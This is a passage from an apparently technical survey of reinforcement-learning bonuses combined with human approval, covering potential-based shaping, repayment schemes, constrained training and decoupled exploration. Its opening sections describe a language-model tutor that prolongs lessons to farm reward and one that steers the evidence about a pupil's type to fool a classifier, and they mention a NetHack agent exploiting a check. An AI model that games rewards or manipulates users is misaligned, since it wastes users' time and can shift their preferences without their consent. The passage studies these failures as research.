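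Wan and colleagues say that the bonuses generally did not hurt quality too much, but two of the three tutors lost about six comparisons in ten. The reward model had learned from comparisons made with the same prompt that Gemini later received for judging quality, so the tutor without a bonus had in effect trained for the test. That makes the 57.5 per cent for gains in log accuracy more impressive. However, for the final version of each tutor, Wan and colleagues chose the one that did best on quality from several candidates with high intrinsic reward, which probably inflated the quality results.

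### Lessons that went on too long

The tutor rewarded for accuracy after every exchange learned to prolong its lessons. As training went on, fewer of its conversations ended within the turn limit, and the average number of turns rose. This happened because the bonus adds up over the exchanges. If the classifier has identified the pupil with a probability of 0.9, each further exchange earns another 0.4, or 3.6 after weighting. Ten exchanges earn 36, whether or not the last nine taught the pupil anything. The tutor is in much the same position as an agent in a state that gives a constant bonus, except that the turn limit eventually ends the lesson.

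In one sample conversation, the pupil mentioned a liking for stories and games in its first reply. This was what the bonus was meant to make the tutor find out, but the tutor went on proposing details for a tale about animals who travel through books, exchange after exchange. Gemini rated the quality of the tutor rewarded for gains in log accuracy above that of this tutor 81 per cent of the time. Rewarding gains did not lengthen lessons, because no further gain is possible once the classifier has identified the pupil. Kong and colleagues saw lengthening similar to this tutor's when they removed the gate from their information reward.

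In this case the bonus itself rewarded behaviour that the designers did not want. The tutor still served its pupils' preferences, winning 63 per cent of the comparisons on that point, but it took up more of their time than necessary.

### Steering the pupil

The tutor rewarded for certainty behaved worse, insisting on hands-on activities in a sample conversation even after the pupil said that it preferred stories. Wan and colleagues found that this tutor beat the one without a bonus on personalisation in 96 per cent of comparisons with pupils who preferred hands-on activities, but in 0.5 per cent with pupils who preferred stories. If the two types are equally common, the average is about 48 per cent, which would make the bonus appear to have had no effect.

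Wan and colleagues call this controlling behaviour. They say the tutor was trying to convince the classifier that the pupil belonged to one particular type. The classifier's input was the whole conversation, including the tutor's messages. A lesson full of experiments and models to build looks like a lesson for a hands-on pupil, particularly if the pupil goes along with it. The tutor could therefore make the classifier certain of the pupil's type without learning anything about the pupil.

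This does not explain why the tutor settled on hands-on lessons, since certainty about stories would have earned the same reward. The lesson scores probably decided it. The reward model had no information about each pupil's preference, so it could only favour whichever style looked better on average, and Wan and colleagues observed similar behaviour in the tutor trained on those scores alone. The quality judge, which also had no information about the pupil's type, rated the tutor rewarded for certainty above all the others. Both rewards then favoured a single style for everybody, and no part of the mixture represented the pupil who wanted stories.

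The intrinsic reward therefore defeated the designers' goal of a tutor that adapts to each pupil, and the approval signal did not penalize this failure. Wan and colleagues conclude that when approval does not depend on the type of user, the bonus has to be tied to the truth about the user, as the accuracy bonuses are.

Their analysis also assumes a classifier that makes the best possible use of everything in the conversation. Such a classifier would give more weight to a pupil's request for stories than to the tutor's enthusiasm for experiments, and would be much harder to fool. They instead used an ordinary language model with a prompt.

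### Simulated pupils and real ones

The tutor could influence how a simulated pupil appeared to the classifier, and perhaps what the pupil said, but not the pupil's type, which the designers had fixed. The experiment shows a tutor steering the evidence about a person, which is a weaker result than steering the person.

A real pupil might come to prefer hands-on lessons after several weeks of them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises this possibility for personalised systems in general, and warns that they might gradually shift what users want towards ends that suit somebody else. The paper argues this point but does not test it. The certainty bonus gives a concrete reason this shift might happen without anyone planning it, because the agent earns as much reward for changing a pupil until its prediction comes true as it does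 for asking the pupil.

Tying the bonus to the pupil's actual preference would then protect the pupil only if the trainers asked about that preference at the right time. If they asked after the lesson, a tutor that had persuaded its pupil to change preference would get the full accuracy bonus. If they asked beforehand, that tutor would lose reward, but so would one whose pupil had discovered for good reasons that experiments were more fun than expected.

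The simulation also had only two styles, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may do less well with users whose traits are complicated or who don't state them explicitly. Neither reward measured learning. In a sample conversation about the circulatory system, the tutor rewarded for gains in log accuracy proposed a story about a superhero who travels through the body. The pupil said it would remember the lesson for a long time, although the tutor had told it almost nothing about how blood circulates.

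### Where a remedy would have to act

The three failures need different fixes. In NetHack, fading out the intrinsic reward would probably have come too late, because once the agent knows how to make a monster look like the oracle, the check gives it a reward of 500 even without Llama 2's preferences. Fixing the check worked without changing the preferences.

A smaller weight on the bonus would help with the tutor that prolonged its lessons, because the bonus rewards the extra exchanges. To make the tutor stop, the reward model would have to lower a lesson's score by more than 3.6 for each unnecessary exchange at a weight of 9, and by more than 0.4 at a weight of 1.

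A smaller weight would help less with the tutor that pressed one style on every pupil, because the lesson scores already pushed it that way. Here the approval signal needs fixing. The certainty reward is the same for either style, so even a modest score penalty for ignoring a pupil's stated preference should be enough to change the tutor's behavior, provided that asking pupils works about as well as pressing them. A comparable penalty would not have stopped the NetHack agent, because the task reward itself reinforced the trick.

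The main measure of success looked good in two of the three cases. A 30 per cent success rate on the oracle task would have been a breakthrough, and the quality judge rated the tutor that ignored half its pupils highly. Klissarov and colleagues found the problem by examining how the agent played, and Wan and colleagues found it by scoring the two types of pupil separately.

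## Bonuses built to leave the best policy unchanged

Inspecting an agent's behaviour reveals an override only after training has produced it. Designers can also try to prevent overrides by building a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the bonus's weight.

The standard way to add a bonus without changing the best policy comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which addresses a failure from the year before. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, with a reward for riding towards it and no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides on the 1999 result, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a row of positions. Every step gives a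 reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step towards the goal gives an extra 3. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat the pair forever.

Ng and colleagues' remedy assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the potential rises by 3 with each position and there is no discounting, a step back loses the 3 that the step forward earned. The two steps then give a total reward of −2, as they would without a bonus.

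### Why the bonus cancels

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The bonus for the first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, the bonus for the next contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and every later state cancels in the same way. If the agent acts for ever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials have an upper and a lower limit, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. Every policy then receives the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The same sum from any later state $s$ gives

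$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible, and $Q'$ is the same quantity with the bonus added. Every action available in $s$ loses the same amount, so the best one stays best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

Bahrpeyma points out that individual steps around a loop can earn positive bonuses, although this is commonly summarised as going in circles earning nothing. Suppose the side state that kept an agent from its goal for a constant 0.10 a step has a potential of −20, and every other state has a potential of 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying earns $0.99 \times (-20) + 20 = 0.2$ a step, twice the bonus that trapped the agent. Leaving earns 20 at once, which equals the discounted value of earning 0.2 a step for ever. Staying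 for one step and then leaving is also worth $0.2 + 0.99 \times 20 = 20$. The agent's bonuses are worth 20 whatever it does, so only the goal affects its decision.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, among bonuses that depend only on the move from one state to the next, no other form leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. A designer who uses another form has to assume more about the environment to get the same guarantee.

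When episodes end, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ no longer disappears, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Suppose two exits are both ten steps away. One, which people approve of, gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0. The other gives no reward and has a potential of 5. The approved exit is worth 0.90 and the other 4.52. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that treating the final state's potential as zero, whichever state it is, restores the guarantee. The tutor that earned a bonus for gains in accuracy collected differences in potential but kept the potential of its final state, so it still had a reason to identify its pupil.

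A bonus that leaves the best policy alone can still speed up the search for it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with such a bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates equal the potential. The potential is in effect a hint about which states are promising, and experience can correct it. (The proof covers agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action, and Bahrpeyma warns against extending it to neural networks.)

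The ideal hint is the true value function $V_*$. It did a lot of damage in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example when the designer used it directly as reward, but it is harmless as a potential. The bonus is 97.1 for entering the intermediate state, 1.9 for going on to the goal, and −99.0 for returning to the common state, so a full cycle adds up to zero. Staying in the intermediate state also gives a bonus of zero, which leaves only the true reward of −1 a step, so staying is no longer attractive.

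### Taking the novelty reward back

Ordinary novelty rewards don't fit this form because they depend on everything the agent has done before, while Ng and colleagues' potential depends only on the current state. Novelty rewards also give a robot a positive bonus both for walking into the next room and for walking back, whereas potential-based bonuses for the round trip sum to zero when there is no discounting.

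Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert them. The agent receives its bonus $F_t$ as usual until the last step of the episode, $N-1$, when it repays everything with interest:

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n$$

If an episode has four steps and the first three each earn a bonus of 1, the final penalty at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 3.06, which exactly cancels the bonuses when all are discounted back to the start. The agent can't change the bonuses it has already collected, and the penalty will cancel any it collects later, so no action changes the total. The proof assumes that the bonus for a step doesn't depend on actions the agent takes afterwards. Prediction error and the random-network bonus meet this condition, but empowerment doesn't, because it measures what the agent could do next.

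Because the bonus cancels out in the end, it can help only until the agent learns this. Forbes and colleagues rely on that learning being slow. The penalty that cancels the bonus comes long after the actions that caused it, so the agent's value estimates are slow to reflect it, and in the meantime the bonus draws the agent into new places. However, a long run of positive bonuses followed by a large penalty teaches the agent that states near the end of an episode are bad, and the goal is usually one of them. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus at each step, which keeps the expected final penalty near zero.

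They tested the method in a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was the weight divided by the number of visits to a position in the current episode. Because this count resets every episode, the bonus does not fade over training. Each table cell gives the millions of training steps the agent needed to reach its final performance level, followed by its average episode length after that.

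| Weight and discount factor | Bonus with repayment | Ordinary bonus | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 0.99 | 1.67, then 36.4 steps | 1.46, then 37.3 steps | 2.95, then 35.9 steps |
| 0.02 and 0.995 | 1.67, then 51.8 steps | 2.88, then 60.5 steps | Did not learn |
| 0.025 and 0.995 | 1.26, then 51.2 steps | 6.07, then 62.0 steps | Did not learn |

With the larger weights, agents that kept their bonus took about ten more steps to reach the goal, as expected if the bonus rewarded wandering. Repayment removed most of those extra steps and sped up learning. In the easiest setting, however, agents with the ordinary bonus learned sooner. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to the other agents discovering the repayment before they had solved the maze. Repayment failed in both harder settings when the average was not subtracted.

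Agents can fail to learn the best policy even when the bonus leaves it unchanged. In the table, agents in the top row found routes through the maze of about 36 steps, while the agents with repayment in the other rows settled at about 51. The shortest route doesn't depend on the bonus, so the agents with repayment did not reach their best policy, probably because the higher discount factor made the task harder to learn.

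Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised the method so that the repayment can come at any later step of the episode, or in instalments, provided that the agent repays each bonus exactly once. With a delay of $D$ steps, the agent receives

$$F'_t = F_t - \gamma^{-D} F_{t-D}$$

once it is past the opening $D$ steps, and settles what remains at the end. A delay as long as the episode gives back the original method, and a delay of zero removes the bonus. They proved that every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policy is a case of this scheme.

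### Montezuma's Revenge

Small grids are an easy test because an agent can often solve them without a bonus. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the random-network bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, where a bonus is close to essential. Every earlier method with a guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged performed poorly.

Agents whose bonus was subtracted at the end of the episode never scored a point, because the amount subtracted grows with the delay to offset discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 collected 1,000 steps before the end means subtracting about 23,000 in the final step, which overwhelms everything else the agent has learned. Shorter delays did better, and a single step did best, but over ten runs agents with that delay still scored significantly lower than agents with the plain bonus. A one-step delay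 rewards the agent only for an increase in novelty over the previous moment, which leaves little of the original incentive.

Forbes and colleagues also tried reducing the bonus's weight linearly to zero by halfway through training, which preserves the best policy by removing the bonus. The agents did well at first, but their performance fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. On this game, the bonus evidently did more than help the agents find a good policy once.

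Their own method lets the agent keep its bonuses and intervenes only where a bonus would reverse a preference. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. $V_E$ and $V_I$ are the estimates for the current policy in the present state, and $Q_E$ is the task estimate for a particular action. The method adds a correction $F_2$ to the bonus $F$:

$$F_2 = \begin{cases} \min(0,\, \Omega - \epsilon) & \text{if } Q_E < V_E \\ \max(0,\, \Omega) & \text{if } Q_E \ge V_E \end{cases} \qquad \Omega = V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s') - F$$

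where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. Suppose the policy expects 10 in task reward and 3 in bonuses. An action would bring 9.8 in task reward, a bonus of 1 now and 2.6 in discounted bonuses later. The combined total is 13.4 against 13, so the bonus makes a slightly worse action look better. $\Omega$ is −0.4, and the correction lowers the bonus to just under 0.6, which brings the total just below 13. If the action would bring only 9 in task reward, the total would be 12.6 and the method would leave the bonus alone. For actions that are at least as good as the policy's average on the task, the correction works in the other direction and raises the bonus when it is too small.

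Because the total bonus may now depend on the agent's actions, the method allows bonuses that cannot be written in terms of a potential. Its proof is weaker, however, because it assumes exact value estimates and assumes that training never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would give a strictly preferable one.

Forbes and colleagues ran three versions of the correction 20 times each, and all three did statistically significantly better than the shrinking weight and the one-step repayment. One version phased the correction in because the estimates are unreliable early in training, and it also beat the plain bonus ($p = 0.038$). Its agent starts training with an uncorrected bonus, so the protection applies in full only towards the end.

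### Potentials over what the agent knows

Repaying a bonus at the end of each episode treats whatever the agent discovered as worthless once the episode is over. Lidayan and colleagues object that the discovery keeps its value, since the agent can use it next time. Their alternative attaches the potential to the agent's knowledge. They treat the entire history of observations, actions and rewards, $h_t$, as part of the state, and define

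$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

The potential $\phi$ can depend on how much the agent has learned as well as on where it is. Without discounting, information gain already has this form, with the agent's certainty about its environment as the potential.

In their example with 100 levers, the potential is the number of different levers tried so far, and the discount factor is 0.9. After $k$ levers, the bonus is $0.9(k+1) - k$ for pulling a new one and $0.9k - k$ for pulling an old one, so it is always 0.9 higher for a new lever. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull gets a bonus of −10, so the bonus no longer favours any lever. Agents trained with this bonus tried more levers than agents with no bonus. Unlike agents trained with the bonus for varied pulls, they still settled on the rewarded lever.

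This guarantee is approximate and holds only late in training. Over one episode, the bonuses add up to the potential at the end minus a constant, so a policy can still gain by raising the potential. But if the potential never falls and has an upper limit, then after some point in training it can rise by no more than some small amount. From then on, the best policy for the sum loses at most about that much true reward. The theorem does not establish when that point comes. For training that shapes a learning procedure across many tasks, Lidayan and colleagues prove an exact result: a bonus is certain to preserve the best learning procedure if and only if it is a difference of potentials over histories. In their example with two slot machines, rewarding the agent based on how often it had pulled the first machine to pay out spoiled learning, but using the same count as a potential made learning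 faster and led to the best strategy.

The choice of potential still decides whether the bonus helps. In Mountain Car, a potential equal to the car's current distance from the valley floor left the best policy unchanged but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back to gather speed. When the potential was instead the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, the agent learned to reach the flag sooner and did not learn to avoid it.

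Lidayan and colleagues also rebuilt the prediction-error bonus so that an agent would not get stuck watching a noisy television. They split the bonus into two potentials. The first is a fixed predictor's error on the current state, which draws the agent to unfamiliar places and cancels like any potential of the state. The second is the best accuracy the learning predictor has reached on a fixed set of examples, which rewards improvement. An agent watching static cannot keep raising that accuracy, so it gains nothing by staying.

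### Maximising the bonus under a constraint

Chen and colleagues leave the bonus as it is and restrict the policy. They ask for the policy with the highest mixed reward among those that lose none of the task reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\text{mixed}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

Here $J$ is the expected return of a policy under each reward. In the side-state example, any delay lowers the return from the goal, so the constraint rules out lingering no matter how large the bonus is. The bonus only affects the choice between policies that do equally well on the task.

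Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so Chen and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable multiplier $\alpha$:

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\, \max_{\pi}\, \Big[ J_{\text{mixed}}(\pi) + \alpha \big( J_{\text{task}}(\pi) - \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi') \big) \Big]$$

Collecting terms shows that the policy $\pi$ trains on $(1+\alpha)$ times the task reward plus the bonus, so raising $\alpha$ reduces the relative weight of the bonus. A separate policy $\pi'$ trains on the task reward alone and serves as the benchmark. Training alternates between the two, and adjusts $\alpha$ by the gap in task return:

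$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta\,\big(J_{\text{task}}(\pi) - J_{\text{task}}(\pi')\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the mixed policy scores 80, the benchmark 100, and $\eta$ is 0.05. Then $\alpha$ rises by 1, and if it was 1 before, the relative weight of the bonus drops from a half to a third. When the mixed policy is ahead, $\alpha$ falls and the bonus counts for more. To save data, the method uses the experience of one policy to estimate the return of the other, which is accurate only while the two behave similarly.

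In the maze with the distracting corridor, $\alpha$ fell for about the first half-million steps while the agent explored, and rose after about a million steps, once the agent had found the goal. This agent did better than one trained on the mixed reward and slightly better than one trained on the goal alone.

The main test used the random-network bonus on the 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game for each method. A run with the constraint had a 65 per cent chance of beating a run trained on the game score alone (confidence interval 62 to 67), while a run with a fixed bonus weight had a 49 per cent chance. The constrained run also had a 59 per cent chance of beating a run whose bonus weight shrank on a schedule. In most games $\alpha$ rose during training. In Carnival it fell near the end as the score jumped, and a schedule that only shrinks the bonus weight could not have reproduced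 this. On a subset of games, the method also did better than the plain bonus with a weight tuned for each game.

On the games where the bonus helps, the average score relative to training on the game score alone was 436 with the constraint (confidence interval 109 to 875) and 385 without it (86 to 757). These intervals overlap so much that the difference is weak evidence of an improvement. The constraint's clearer benefit is preventing harm on other games. Preliminary results were less consistent when Pathak's prediction-error bonus replaced the random network, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the starting value of $\alpha$ and its step size may need adjusting for each bonus.

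Forbes and colleagues point out that this procedure, unlike theirs, has no proof that it preserves the best policies. The exact constraint would preserve them by definition, but in practice the agent is compared with a benchmark policy, which is its own attempt at the task. If the benchmark policy has found no reward, the mixed policy can satisfy the constraint without earning any, so the constraint doesn't limit the bonus. This helps early on but gives no protection on a task that the benchmark never learns.

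### What remains unprotected

These guarantees concern the policy that training would reach if it succeeded completely. In Montezuma's Revenge, repaying the bonus guaranteed that the best policy stayed the same, but the trained agents scored nothing. Implementation can also stop the bonuses from canceling. Bahrpeyma describes agents that learn from stored experience while their potential changes. If the stored bonus combines the old potential of one state with the new potential of the next, the terms no longer cancel. Adding a constant to every potential makes no difference in theory, but even this has changed how well neural networks learn.

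The guarantees also don't restrain the agent during training. Repayment works because the agent chases the bonus until it learns that the bonus will be deducted at the end. In a game, this wastes only computer time. If the tutor that prolonged its lessons were teaching real pupils, a converted bonus would still lengthen those lessons until the tutor learned about the deduction.

For language models, the conversion can defeat the purpose of the bonus. Suppose a model writes one reply, each token earns a potential-based bonus without discounting, and the finished reply has a potential of zero. Every possible reply to prompt $x$ then receives the same total bonus, $-\Phi(x)$. In the exact solution for RLHF, this multiplies each probability by the same factor, $e^{-\Phi(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The best policy is therefore unchanged, so the bonus cannot provide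 the lasting variety that Sun and colleagues wanted. The conversion also cancels a reward for agreeing with the majority, because that reward is given once, for the whole reply, and subtracted at the same step. The exact constraint would allow variety only among replies that tie for the highest score, and a reward model's scores seldom tie.

The most serious limit of all these methods is that they preserve the best policy under the approval signal, even where that signal is wrong. If a reward model overrates some unfamiliar reply so much that it scores highest, a converted novelty reward won't change that, and may lead the agent to the reply sooner during training. The constraint also requires the agent to score as highly as a benchmark that may itself have learned to exploit the reward model. If it has, an agent that doesn't exploit the error violates the constraint, and $\alpha$ rises until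 the reward model's score outweighs whatever reward was steering the agent away from the error. In NetHack, subtracting the reward for Llama 2's preferences at the end of each game would likewise have left the 500 points for a hallucinated oracle in place.

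## Giving human feedback and curiosity separate jobs

Most of the remedies so far add a bonus to approval, then limit what the bonus can do. Designers can instead give each signal a different job. For example, one signal might determine what the agent tries, while the other determines what it learns from the result. Designers then don't have to set how much novelty is worth relative to approval.

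### Advice about the next action

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of combining human feedback with a task reward, using the car that must gather speed in a valley before it can climb out. A trainer watched the car and gave positive or negative feedback, and a model $\hat H(s,a)$ learned to predict that feedback for action $a$ in state $s$. Knox and Stone then froze the model and trained a new agent on the task reward. This agent estimated the return $Q(s,a)$ it could expect from each action. The table lists eight ways of using $\hat H$ to help the agent, judged by the reward it collected over 500 attempts.

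| Use of the trainer's model | Result compared with the task reward alone |
|---|---|
| Add it to $Q$, but only when choosing an action | Best of the eight |
| Let it choose the action on a random share of steps | Second best |
| Add it to the reward | Better |
| Add it to $Q$ both for choosing actions and for learning | Better |
| Use it as the starting value of $Q$ | Slightly better at most |
| Turn it into a potential-based bonus | Little difference |
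| Offer its favourite action as an extra option | Better with one trainer's model, worse with another's |
| Give it to the agent as an extra input | Worse |

In the first three methods, the model's influence shrank by 2 per cent after every attempt, so it halved about every 34 attempts.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the first four methods with a range of weights and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The two methods that affect only the choice of action did best on both tasks. Adding the trainer's model to the reward made no significant difference on the pole task, even at the best weight they tried.

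Suppose, for example, that the agent estimates that accelerating left is worth 10 and right 9.5, while the trainer's model scores them 0.2 and 0.8. With a weight of 1 on the trainer's scores, the totals are 10.2 and 10.3, so the agent goes right. If going right really is worth only 9.5, the agent's estimate stays at 9.5, and it returns to going left once the weight falls below about 0.83. The bad advice leads to some poor choices but does not change what counts as success. If the trainer's scores were part of the reward, an extra 0.6 on every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, would add up to 60 to the estimated value of going right, and the agent would have to unlearn that later.

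The second signal in these experiments was a task reward that defined success, not an intrinsic reward, and Knox and Stone describe the human model as "guidance but not an objective". For an agent trained on approval and novelty, their result suggests reversing these roles, so that novelty influences which action the agent takes and only approval trains its estimates, though they did not test this.

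### Curiosity first, approval afterwards

*PEBBLE* (2021) uses curiosity first and human feedback second. A simulated robot begins by learning to maximise state entropy, which spreads its time over as many situations as possible, without human feedback. The method starts this way because an untrained robot moves almost at random, so clips of its behaviour look much alike and a teacher can convey very little by comparing them. After this phase, a teacher compares pairs of short clips, a reward model trains on the answers, and the robot trains on that model's rewards alone. Whenever the reward model changes, the method recalculates the rewards for all the robot's stored experience so that the robot doesn't learn from outdated ones.

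*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared PEBBLE with an older method of learning from preferences on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE did better in most cases, especially with the arm. Both methods began with the same curiosity-driven phase, so the gap must come from PEBBLE's other features, such as its reuse of old experience. The study also varied the teacher, which was a program, and both methods often did poorly when it gave wrong answers, for instance by reversing a tenth of its choices. Limiting curiosity to the opening phase doesn't protect against these errors, because the robot's only objective after that phase comes from the teacher's answers.

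Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, used a similar opening phase for a simulated drone that had to fly continuous vertical loops, but afterwards they combined human feedback and curiosity in one reward. They trained five reward models and added a random, non-negative bonus to the average score. The bonus was typically larger where the models disagreed, and it averages about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the five scores. RUNE, the earlier method that rewards disagreement, shrinks its bonus on a schedule. Merk and colleagues instead train their reward models to keep the average disagreement on the recorded clips near 0.05, so the bonus need not fade.

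With 1,000 comparisons from a program, the full method earned 88.4 per cent as much as an agent trained directly on a hand-written reward, against 55.2 per cent for the older method. It is unclear how much the bonus contributed. Adding it to an intermediate version lowered the average reward from 281 to 154, and the average rose to 382 only when the worst reward model was also reset before each round of training. Each version had three runs, with widely varying results, and none of these tests left out the opening phase.

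Merk and colleagues then replaced the program with a person, who supplied 1,000 usable comparisons. The resulting policy flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone. The same person had written the hand-made reward, but agreed with it on only 60.7 per cent of the pairs, excluding ties. Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which are easy to see but hard to write into a formula.

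### People who steer the exploration

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduces Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method in which people's comparisons determine where the agent explores but are not used in its training objective.

The designers first give the agent a goal, such as a particular arrangement of blocks. People look at two situations that the agent has already reached and pick the one closer to the goal. A model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula turns these choices into an estimated distance $f(s,g)$ between any situation $s$ and the goal $g$. The method then draws a starting point from the situations the agent has reached, with probability

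$$P(s) \propto e^{-\alpha f(s,g)}$$

The agent returns to that situation and acts at random from there. The method then treats the places the agent reached as if they had been its goals, and trains the policy to repeat the actions that led to them. The policy gradually learns to reach more places, until the real goal is among them.

Suppose the agent has reached three situations with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. With $\alpha = 1$, it starts from them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. If people's mistakes have given the most promising situation the largest distance, the agent still starts there about one time in eleven, so the mistakes slow it down but don't stop it. With $\alpha = 5$, it would start there only about once in 22,000 attempts, so $\alpha$ must be low enough that the agent doesn't rely too heavily on the comparisons.

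Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, including stacking blocks, using a kitchen and finding a way through a maze. When a program supplied the comparisons, HuGE eventually matched a version that always explored from the best available situation. It beat novelty-based exploration and a method that trained the agent on a reward learned from comparisons. Adding noise to the comparisons slowed learning, but it still succeeded. For the kitchen task, they collected 2,678 comparisons from 109 people in 13 countries, and the agent learned better from these than from the program's answers. A real robot learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 comparisons over 20 hours, with five demonstrations to start from.

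HuGE requires the robot to be reset before each attempt. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) removed that requirement in a successor called GEAR, described in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*. With GEAR, the robot alternates between heading for the goal and returning to the start. Without resets, HuGE often chose starting points the robot could not reach from where it was, and the robot got stuck. GEAR chooses only starting points that it estimates the robot can reach. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room with 453 comparisons from 40 people over eight hours, and a robot arm learned to push a bowl with 200 comparisons in one hour. Both began with ten demonstrations.

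Human comparisons no longer define success in HuGE, so the goal has to express human intent. The policy succeeds if it ends the episode at or close enough to the goal. A robot that smashes a plate on the way does just as well, unless the goal includes an intact plate, and people who object can't use their comparisons to say so. A wrong goal would make the objective wrong, as a wrong approval signal does in ordinary training.

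HuGE therefore suits tasks in which people can easily specify the result but not how to reach it. It is a poor fit for aerial loops, where people care about how the drone flies, and for tutoring sessions, which have no obvious final state to use as the goal. In such cases the human judgements contain most of the intent, and using them only to direct exploration would discard it. SENIOR, by Ni and colleagues, keeps both uses. Its comparisons train the reward model and also steer the novelty bonus, so one wrong answer can distort both.

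### One policy explores and another learns

Approval can remain the objective if a separate policy does the exploring. This explorer trains on a novelty reward, alone or mixed with approval, and is used only to collect experience. The policy that people eventually use trains on that experience with approval as its only reward. The side state that trapped an agent with a constant bonus would then trap only the explorer.

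*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) tested this arrangement with a programmed task reward in place of approval. The first environment is a grid where the agent must move right on every row to reach a reward in the far corner, so curiosity and the task largely reward the same behavior. The second is a hallway where the agent must stop at a goal and stay there to keep earning reward. The table gives the average return over all of training for an agent trained on the sum and for the second policy of a pair, both using the same basic algorithm.

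| Task | Count bonus, one policy | Count bonus, two policies | Prediction error, one policy | Prediction error, two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 20 rows | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Grid, 24 rows | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Hallway, goal at the far end | −0.33 | 0.55 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Hallway, goal in the middle | −0.06 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

On these grids, the second policy did worse. In the hallways it helped with the count bonus, as one would expect where exploring interferes with earning reward, but the results with prediction error were mixed. All the agents fell far short of the best possible return in these hallways, about 3.4. In most hallways, the two-policy agent found the best behaviour in some of its five runs but not all. In some of the harder tasks, this version and one other two-policy version reached high returns after up to 40 per cent fewer episodes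 than the best single-policy agents. A third version did best on the grids but earned little in the hallways.

An agent with two policies still needs a weight on the bonus, because the explorer trains on the sum of reward and bonus, and its choices determine what the other policy can learn from. Schäfer and colleagues tried nine weights from 0.01 to 100. On a small grid, the two-policy agent did nearly as well as possible with almost all of them. In a hallway, no method learned much when the weight was very small or very large, although the two-policy agents were slightly less sensitive to it. Training the explorer on the bonus alone removes the need for a weight. *PEBBLE* does this in its opening phase, and so does *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trains both policies at once from a shared store of experience.

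The cost is that the explorer's experience may be a poor guide to the behaviour people want. To learn from another policy's experience, an algorithm can multiply each recorded step by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{task}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{explore}}(a \mid s)}$$

which corrects for how often each policy would have taken the action. If the explorer takes an action 1 per cent of the time and the task policy would take it 90 per cent of the time, that step counts 90 times, and a few such steps can dominate the update. Schäfer and colleagues found that drops in performance tended to coincide with unstable values of $\rho$. When the explorer trained on the bonus alone, the two policies drifted further apart. The second policy still solved the small grid but suffered in a hallway. A KL penalty that kept the policies close made the results steadier. However, if the penalty applies to the task policy,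 the explorer's behaviour becomes part of that policy's objective, which is what the separation was meant to prevent.

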